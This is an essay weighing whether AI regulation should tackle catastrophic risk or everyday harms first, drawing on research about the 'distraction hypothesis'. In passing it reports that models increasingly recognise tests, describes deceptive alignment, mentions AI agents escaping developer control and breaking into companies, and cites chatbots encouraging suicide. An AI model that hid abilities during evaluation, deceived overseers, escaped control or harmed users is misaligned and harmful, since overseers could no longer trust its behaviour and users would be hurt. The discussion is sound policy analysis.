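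The first half of the argument is weaker, because a law does not help people unless somebody enforces it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) observes that many of the agencies that regulate daily life do not specialize in technology, and urges them to hire people who understand AI. If no official can investigate a person's complaint, the law may do little for that person.

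Catastrophic risk is also less neglected than it was in 2023. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI, and CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models from five leading companies before release. The remaining gap in the United States is that no body can require a test and then block a release because of the result. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process.

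Addressing everyday harms often requires more staff and money for agencies that already have the legal power to act, while frontier testing requires new legal powers. This is a fair argument for focusing the next statute on catastrophic risk, but a much weaker one for assigning the next hundred AI specialists to it.

### A few developers or millions of users

A frontier regulator could start with a handful of companies, since training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, while an inspector looking for biased programs for screening job applicants might have to visit thousands of employers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department once every few months with information such as safety test results. In comments on the proposal, the affected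 companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

In the model, this claim means that C is small, which seems to conflict with the lead-time argument that C is large. The two can be reconciled if receiving reports is quick but learning to judge them is slow. In that case, having few companies saves less time than it first appears to. Judging reports is also getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

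The number of developers may not stay small, either. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model, R1, on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, was among those that found the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic expects abilities like those of Mythos to spread soon, possibly to people who aren't committed to using them safely. The most dangerous release could then come from a company abroad, even if an American regulator had excellent relations with five others.

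Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of a frontier model, which would address outdated thresholds but not foreign developers. Tractability is therefore a better reason to start soon than to expect the arrangement to last.

Regulating developers can also address some everyday harms. Texas, for example, already prohibits companies from developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Hiring bias is harder to address this way when it comes from an employer's own records.

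### Does this order suit the large companies?

Critics such as Marcus and Gebru suspect that warnings of catastrophe benefit the companies that issue them. On this view, large developers welcome rules on extreme risk because smaller rivals can't afford to comply as they can, and because legislators then have less time to address the harm the large developers' products do now. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

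Some evidence supports this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals, notes that OpenAI openly called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. Licensing can protect established companies by making it harder for new ones to enter a market. CSIS also found that the strictest state bills failed and that those that passed were modest and matched what the industry already did.

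Defenders reply that companies have fought binding rules on catastrophic risk, which they would be unlikely to do if the rules benefited them. The industry strongly resisted SB 1047 before it was vetoed. One of the bill's most disputed provisions would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from their bill after fierce opposition. California's added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage. Most of these bills also apply only to very large developers, so they place little direct burden on small competitors.

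The companies want different things. Winter and Bullock report that some leading developers have asked for compulsory audits, and Illinois has passed a law requiring them. After the Fable episode, Anthropic called for strong rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would protect the public and ensure that Anthropic's rivals faced the same costs.

The record of opposition is good evidence against the claim that rules on catastrophe as such are a corporate project. It does not rule out a narrower charge, that companies resist the expensive rules and accept the cheap ones, leaving a law that requires little beyond what they were already doing. This matters for deciding which rules should come first, because c is the harm a regime would actually remove. A law that only made existing safety documents compulsory might have a small c, however large the danger, and so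 a weak claim to go first.

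## Why start with everyday harms?

People who would start with everyday harms can point to victims who already exist. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes several cases:

- The US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and, as a result, bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children.
- Chatbots have encouraged people to kill themselves. The lawsuits that followed include one over a teenager's death and one against Google over a man's.
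- UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, allegedly denied claims with the help of a model that was usually wrong. The lawsuit, from 2023, put the error rate at 90%.

The evidence varies in strength. The charge against UnitedHealth is still unproven, and a conversation in which a chatbot encourages suicide doesn't prove that the person would otherwise have lived. The school bombing is the deadliest case and the hardest to classify. It killed at least 100 people, twice SB 53's threshold of 50, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk seems not to cover it if officers directed the strike. No labor or consumer agency could investigate it either. Grossman sees the same habit of handing morally serious decisions to machines in both the bombing and the insurance case.

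### What certainty is worth

These cases show that everyday harm is real, but not how large it is. Smith's rule needs a yearly total for e, and a list of cases doesn't provide one. Critics who ask where estimates of c come from could ask the same about e.

The difference is that nobody doubts that e is above zero. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan call a risk speculative if further research might show that it doesn't exist. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Kapoor and Narayanan also class a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative. The comparison supports doing research before imposing restrictions. But astronomers could resolve the uncertainty only because they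 already had telescopes, so the comparison also supports hiring people who can test AI models.

On the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories expected runaway AI to require an unpredictable scientific advance, whereas existing systems were already hurting people. The first half of that argument has weakened since AI agents escaped their developers' control in 2026.

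AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, objects to the method behind many warnings of extinction. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Michele Loi, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp write that they take long-term risks seriously and oppose only their dominance. The method they criticize counts all future generations, so even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any benefit to people alive now. Human rights lose out in this calculation because dignity has no natural numerical value. Loi and colleagues think that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could inform each other, but not while the method guarantees that long-term safety takes priority.

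This is a good objection to arguments that count future generations. It is much weaker against the winter blackout, whose victims would be people alive today with rights of their own. The evidence of dominance is also thin. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, but they give no comparable figure for work on accountability. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, sees dominance in public debate too, but experiments are needed to test whether alarm about catastrophe reduces concern about everyday harms.

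AlgorithmWatch instead puts rights first. It develops assessments of how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights, and it has tested whether chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation worked in German and Swiss elections. The safeguards did not reliably recognize regional candidates. Safety testers do similar work when they probe a model for failures that its developer missed.

### Harms that happen often enough to learn from

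A regulator of everyday harms can find out fairly quickly whether a rule works. If the screening program in the hiring case treated men and women alike, a gap as large as 30 passes to 15 among 100 men and 100 women would appear by chance about 1% of the time. After the company changes the program, the regulator can check whether the gap has closed among the next few hundred applicants.

If a new regime halved the 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe in the worked example, the chance of a century without a catastrophe would rise from 82% to 90%. These chances are so close that a regulator who saw no catastrophe for a hundred years would have almost no evidence of whether the regime had worked.

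Kapoor and Narayanan think ordinary use also filters out dangerous systems. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it takes the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down at once. Organizations give a system more important work only after it has done well at less important work, so one that misreads instructions should fail long before anyone trusts it with a power station.

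But someone has to collect the feedback. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, takes its cases from news reports and so misses whatever journalists don't cover. They want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, and to count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits.

A more serious difficulty is that a catastrophe may come from a kind of failure unlike those seen in small cases. The filter depends on a system behaving the same way when the stakes are low as when they are high. A system could behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem and expect developers to have the advantage, because developers can examine a model's internal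 workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. But models are getting better at recognizing tests, which weakens any filter based on their behavior.

Criminals who use a model to break into a network don't wait until it has been shown to work in an office. A regulator would not have learned from even a thousand complaints about hiring software that a model was about to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

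Skills learned from regulating everyday harms could carry over to catastrophic risks. A regulator that has spent years on hiring software knows how to get records from an unwilling company, run a reporting channel and question engineers about a model's training. Lazar and colleagues ask why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it won't deal with the AI it has. In the three-year case, experience with everyday harms would have to save more than 1.4 years to change the order. That seems possible for legal powers and reporting channels, but much less likely for tests of a model's hacking or biological weapons capabilities, because those tests need scarce specialists whom a hiring regulator would have no reason to employ.

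A regulator focused on catastrophic risks can also learn something from tests and near misses. The break-ins of 2026 provided several near misses in one summer.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

Kapoor and Narayanan call AI a "normal" technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies need time to build products and reorganize work around them.

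Their policy for dangers along the way is resilience, which they define, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A government prepares before anything goes wrong, so that less goes wrong and the damage is smaller. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets;
- building capacity, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers and more technical experts in government;
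- direct defenses, such as early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for software makers who want to use AI to find flaws;
- spreading AI widely, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth helps if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend it, with caution and a readiness to change course.

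They reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can get powerful AI, for instance by requiring licenses or banning open-weight models. Their reasons are partly practical. Many organizations know how to build capable models, training costs keep falling, and criminals ignore licenses. A model also has no information about what a user plans to do with its work. A persuasive email may be for an advertisement or for a fraud. Email filters and secure browsers stop the fraudulent email regardless of who or what wrote it.

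Kapoor and Narayanan also think that nonproliferation would make other risks worse. If a few companies control the best models, thousands of products depend on each one, and a single flaw exposes them all. In the 2000s computer worms spread widely because so many people ran Microsoft Windows. A policy that depends on secrecy also fails suddenly if somebody steals a model, leaving people who have prepared no other defense unprotected. The favored companies also become richer and more powerful, which adds to the inequality and political influence that Kapoor and Narayanan consider the more important danger if AI is a normal technology. Concentrating control may help against a superintelligence while spreading it may help against everything else, and they don't believe compromise can remove this conflict.

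The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) challenged them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, after the cyber advances of spring 2026. He accepted that AI's economic effects looked normal so far, but he didn't think its dangers were normal, since even developers don't know in advance what a new model will be able to do. He thought this justified extraordinary rules, including bans on selling some products.

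Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that hasn't appeared yet, burdens people who wouldn't cause it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order against Fable 5, issued three weeks later, seems to have done all three.

They based their argument about cyberattacks on history. For years, free software has found flaws on a scale no unaided person could match, and it became mainly a tool of defense. But they admitted that the early internet went through a bad period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that AI might bring another, putting schools, hospitals and power grids "at real risk". They thought restricting access might help briefly, but open models were only months behind the best closed ones.

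They also admitted that governments had invested little in resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a ban needs only one decision by the executive. In the scheduling model, resilience may have a long build time. A policy that works well once it exists can still be a poor starting point if nobody manages to build it.

Resilience also differs from starting with everyday harms. In the blackout case, a resilience policy would pay for the electricity company to find and fix its flaws before attackers do, and for hospitals to have backup power. These measures protect against a catastrophe but do nothing for the woman rejected by the screening program. Winter and Bullock also want several of the "no regret" measures first, including technical experts in government and protection for whistleblowers. The argument is therefore a strong objection to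 starting with restricted access, but a weaker one to starting with catastrophic risk in some other way.

### When small harms add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether catastrophic risks and everyday harms, treated so far as competing priorities, are separate at all. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers, and she distinguishes two routes to it. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse.

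She illustrates the accumulative route with a story set around 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake media have left people unsure whom to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments, too distrusted to coordinate, fail to restore order, and regional wars spread. As in the smaller case of the winter blackout, everyday harms help determine whether society recovers.

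In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could lead to catastrophe without a final shock. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output went to workers, who spent it on what they wanted. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't. Wages shrink, and people lose influence as consumers and as workers who can strike. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to shape the laws that might have restrained them. These losses of economic and political influence make each other harder to reverse.

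| | Decisive | Accumulative | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system with the wrong goals | Many AI systems that each cause limited damage | AI that outcompetes people at most work and decisions |
| How it ends | A sudden disaster | A modest shock to a weakened society | People can no longer command resources or influence events |
| Suggested response | International control of advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons | Many bodies that watch separate sectors and share data | Measures to protect human influence and track its loss, though nobody has a full plan |

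If everyday harms contribute to a catastrophe, an everyday regime also prevents some catastrophic loss. In the three-year case, c was 20 and e was 8. Suppose a fifth of c comes from accumulated everyday harms that the everyday regime would stop. Moving those 4 units from c to e makes c 16 and e 12, and both ratios become 4 units for each year of building. If the share is larger than a fifth, the government should start with everyday harms. This is a modest requirement, and people who reject every forecast of sudden takeover could still accept it.

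Nobody knows the true share, however. Kasirzadeh gives no way to tell how close a society is to the threshold and leaves that to future research. Loi and colleagues propose a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy, and governments lose the ability to cooperate and then fail to deal with threats to human survival. They suspect a bias against such chains but acknowledge that it would need empirical study.

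Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose jobs or privacy may organize and fight back, and such conflict has often changed the course of technologies. Kulveit et al. do consider resistance, but expect it to weaken as people lose the economic power behind it. How much it weakens probably depends on whether people react before they lose their bargaining power, which is a reason to act early but doesn't predict what will happen.

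Everyday regulation is also poorly suited to gradual disempowerment. If a regulator makes the company remove the bias from its screening program, the rejected woman gets a fair chance, but the company can now lawfully use the program even more and leave fewer decisions to people. Kulveit and colleagues even describe a version in which people grow richer while their influence disappears. A regulator that acts on complaints would probably receive few in that case.

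Waiting could also do less harm if catastrophe develops slowly. Damage that builds over thirty years may not change much during a four-year delay, unless some of it is permanent.

Accumulation thus makes the choice less clear rather than settling it. Kasirzadeh doesn't rank the two routes. She wants central oversight of the most advanced AI and many bodies that each oversee a sector. Kapoor and Narayanan also pay attention to slow damage, but they doubt it would be existential. They worry less about attackers than about companies' ordinary use of AI for profit.

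### Is this order too slow?

A fast-rising c is the greatest problem for starting with everyday harms. In the earlier example, where c grew by 5 every year, delaying the catastrophe regime caused 90 units of harm, while delaying the everyday regime caused 32.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would remove little of that loss, because others soon catch up. Suppose the catastrophe regime only restricts access and delays each new danger by six months. If the yearly loss grows by 5 units each year, the regime lowers it by about 2.5 units at any given time. Going without the regime for three years then adds 7.5 units of loss instead of 90, so everyday harms should go first. The result would change if defenders used the extra months well, as Anthropic's partners tried to do with Mythos.

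The reply doesn't cover danger inside the leading companies. A model that escapes its developer's control can do damage before any rival has a copy, however quickly rivals catch up. Testing and inspecting those few companies could still remove a large part of c. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that a well-defended power grid resists an attack whether a person or an AI system is behind it. That is true of well-defended grids, but by their own account many grids are not well defended yet.

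Their position has also become more conditional. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization that will measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and want resilience to become central to a broad set of defenses that also includes alignment. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly with better models, so this result could soon be out of date.

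An early warning is useful only if the government can act on it. A government that had spent its first years regulating hiring software and chatbots would still need model testers and secure facilities, which Winter and Bullock say take years to assemble. A government that starts with everyday harms would therefore be wise to hire some of those testers at the beginning, even if it leaves most of the regime for catastrophic risks until later.

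## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from everyday harms?

Some people who want governance to start with everyday harms also rely on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that warnings of catastrophe draw concern or action away from those harms. In September, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction gives technology executives a convenient way to avoid confronting the harm their products already do. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. In November, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) made a similar argument about strained power grids, water use and exploited workers.

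The hypothesis is that everyday harms would have received more concern, or more action, if there had been fewer warnings of catastrophe. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. A rise in concern about everyday harms does not refute the hypothesis, because concern might have risen further without the warnings, and a fall would not prove it, because people may have turned their attention to a war or the price of food.

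Most people who claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from everyday harms don't explain how, but Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine. They argued that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about where to direct their limited attention, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. Regulators may then design rules for superintelligence that suit other problems badly. A limit on open-source models, for example, might make it harder to keep AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues objected to making research on extinction a global priority, though they did not want it to stop.

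Because resources are limited, talk of catastrophe could displace other subjects, but those subjects may have nothing to do with AI. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 26% of the population disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, reported that 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change. Warnings about one danger of AI could also make people notice others. The answer may differ for public concern, media coverage, money and lawmaking.

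### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested how talk of catastrophe affects public concern. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

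Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about present dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophic risks, everyday harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question combined two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected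 for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause everyday harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
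| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of everyday harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of everyday harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from everyday harms, the changes for those harms should be negative, but only one of the seven changes is. It is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June result does not rule out a small effect, since the published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. Participants also thought everyday harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

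Hoes and Gilardi recruited their samples from Prolific, an online panel, and balanced them for gender and ideology, but that does not make them representative of either country. Participants read a few headlines once and answered in the same survey, so months of coverage could have a different effect. The rating scales also allowed them to rate everything highly. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a committee can't spend the same hearing time on both.

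A comparison of this kind cannot show whether legislators or funders are distracted, even with a much larger sample. Suppose the extinction statement had led a Senate committee to cancel a hearing on hiring software. The people who read the extinction headlines and the control group would have lost the same hearing, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. Richards and colleagues' account relies on people copying each other's focus, which also affects both groups alike. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but regards funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present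 problems.

The experiments fit the results of tests of an older idea, the "finite pool of worry". The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying about a new threat makes them worry less about an old one. Earlier studies had found that concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession. The COVID-19 pandemic tested the idea much more severely.

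Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, they rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, their rating of its seriousness for themselves and their families fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Wildfires and climate protests between the surveys may have offset some loss of concern, though only 3% of the sample had joined a youth climate strike or had a family member who did.

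*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), by Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues, reports a similar result in the United States, Italy and China, where worry about climate change did not fall as worry about COVID-19 rose. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, however, describes the evidence as mixed and cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts. Still, a pandemic that closed schools barely reduced concern about the climate, so a week of posts about extinction is unlikely to make many people stop caring about their jobs, and the distraction hypothesis is probably wrong about public concern.

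### From concern to action

Concern matters more to politicians when people act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The authors work in advocacy and want the public to demand rules that would reduce catastrophic risks along with other harms.

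They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages picked at random, from which the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. The themes came out as follows:

- Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, whose three messages also gave the most consistent results.
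- Weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
- Respondents more often rejected messages on inequality and mental health. One message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting reality, pulled the mental health score down. Without it, the theme's average was zero, which means that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst.
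- Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth.

These scores are relative, so they show which message people preferred but not how many would sign a petition after reading it. The test did not measure distraction either, since nobody read only about extinction before judging the other themes. The results do make one version of the hypothesis less plausible, because if warnings of extinction move the fewest people to act, they are unlikely to draw much support away from a campaign about jobs or children.

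Search data suggest the same. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023 at a very low level, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Searches for both terms rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, but searches for "AI suicide" rose far more. The authors acknowledge that search figures jump with the news and may not predict lasting interest.

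Their fieldwork ended before AI agents broke into real companies. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the argument for safeguards that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, went on to the attack on Hugging Face, and finished with catastrophe. Focus groups are small and these had no control group, so this is only suggestive. Still, people who heard about both kinds of danger seem to have seen them as connected.

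### Media coverage

Attention to climate change fell more than worry about it during the pandemic. In Evensen and colleagues' data, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%, while survey respondents' opinions hardly changed. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, then recovered temporarily that autumn during record wildfires. Smirnov and Hsieh, in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found fewer climate tweets on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. They read this as support for the finite pool of worry, but people can tweet less about a problem that still worries them.

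Sisco and colleagues propose that people have a finite pool of attention. An early summary of their work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As news coverage of COVID-19 grew, coverage of climate change and terrorism fell. Coverage of unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was damaging, rose.

The answer depends partly on whether extinction and biased hiring are unrelated, as COVID-19 and terrorism were, or connected, as COVID-19 and unemployment were. Both involve the same technology and companies, which suggests a connection. But a journalist covering an escaped AI agent has no particular reason to mention biased hiring.

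Catastrophe did not dominate the news for most of the period after ChatGPT appeared. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to sort the harms described in English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in several categories. Among American articles that reported a harm, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental damage, 31.1% covered malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content. Failures and limits of AI systems appeared in 20.0%, and that category includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, so extinction's share must have been smaller.

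The team could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles it had identified, partly because of paywalls. It also pooled almost three years of news, which hides any change after the extinction statement of May 2023.

Google searches allow a rough comparison between the months from ChatGPT's launch to the surge of spring 2023 and the period after the surge. Searches for "AI ethics" were higher in the later period by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies. Searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons were half a standard deviation lower. Critics who focused on everyday harms, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge.

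General excitement about AI could explain all of this. In a simple statistical model that controls for overall interest in AI, searches about extinction have a small negative link with searches about copyright, a small positive link with searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and no clear link with searches about most other topics. The model assumes that no other hidden factor drives both kinds of search, which is hard to believe when one news story can prompt both. Follower counts are also an imperfect measure, because reporters who need a reply to a warning of extinction may call a critic and print only the critic's views on extinction.

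Interest in extinction later faded. In March 2026 a podcast page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), treated it as a subject people had moved on from. Coxon then resigned, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the views of Coxon's post at more than 110 million. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) gives lower figures for similar posts, with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in May 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026.

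Lichtenberg's explanation conflicts with the distraction hypothesis. By September, many Americans were already angry about data centers, and he thinks this anger helped prepare an audience for Coxon. Polls had shown opinion turning in February and March, and a recent one found that 77% worried about higher electricity rates. These harms are present and local, though they come more from building AI than from using it, so they are not quite everyday harms in the sense that a biased decision is. He also suggests a less flattering cause, an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more believable because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of how large the risk is.

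The polls came before the surge, so they can't show how it affected later coverage of everyday harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) tracked the harms that people describe on Reddit. Posts about the privacy and security of AI agents increased quickly, complaints about employers adopting AI too early grew steadily, and grief over discontinued AI companions came in bursts. Many of these changes followed new products and updates. This suggests that people's own experience keeps some everyday harms in view whatever the headlines are about, though attention on Reddit may not reflect attention in the press.

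It is therefore more plausible that talk of catastrophe draws media coverage away from everyday harms than that it reduces public concern about them. A big enough story can displace others for some weeks, and this may have happened in September 2026. The data up to 2024 show no sign that warnings of extinction have displaced coverage of everyday harms for long.

### Money

Foundations that paid for work on everyday harms did not obviously cut back after the 2023 surge in talk of catastrophe. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than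 $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years.

A few grants are weak evidence. Foundations take months to approve them, so Ford may have decided on its August grants before the extinction statement appeared. The groups are also well known, and smaller ones could have lost money without anyone noticing. The alarm may even have helped by prompting foundations to give money in response.

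Open Philanthropy's $336 million for alignment research is evidence of distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to accountability work, and Open Philanthropy may never have intended to spend it that way. The claim that talk of catastrophe took money from work on everyday harms in 2023 therefore has little support. The grants are too old to be evidence about the response to the alarm of 2026.

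### Lawmaking

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers first shifts resources and legislative attention away from existing harms. At the end of that month President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy. But introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time, so these bills are poor evidence that Congress gave the subjects serious attention.

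The order helped to persuade Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who had co-written the reply to the extinction statement with Lazar and Howard. He said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from everyday harms. He thought it had distracted neither individuals, whose opinions Hoes and Gilardi had tested, nor the groups that lobby for policy. He also thought that campaigners on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

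Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the hypothesis. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects closely related to human extinction, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organizers said national governments and existing international talks were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labor is reasonable if those governments and talks actually address these problems. The summit also could not make law, so its unbalanced agenda may have reduced publicity for everyday harms but had little other effect.

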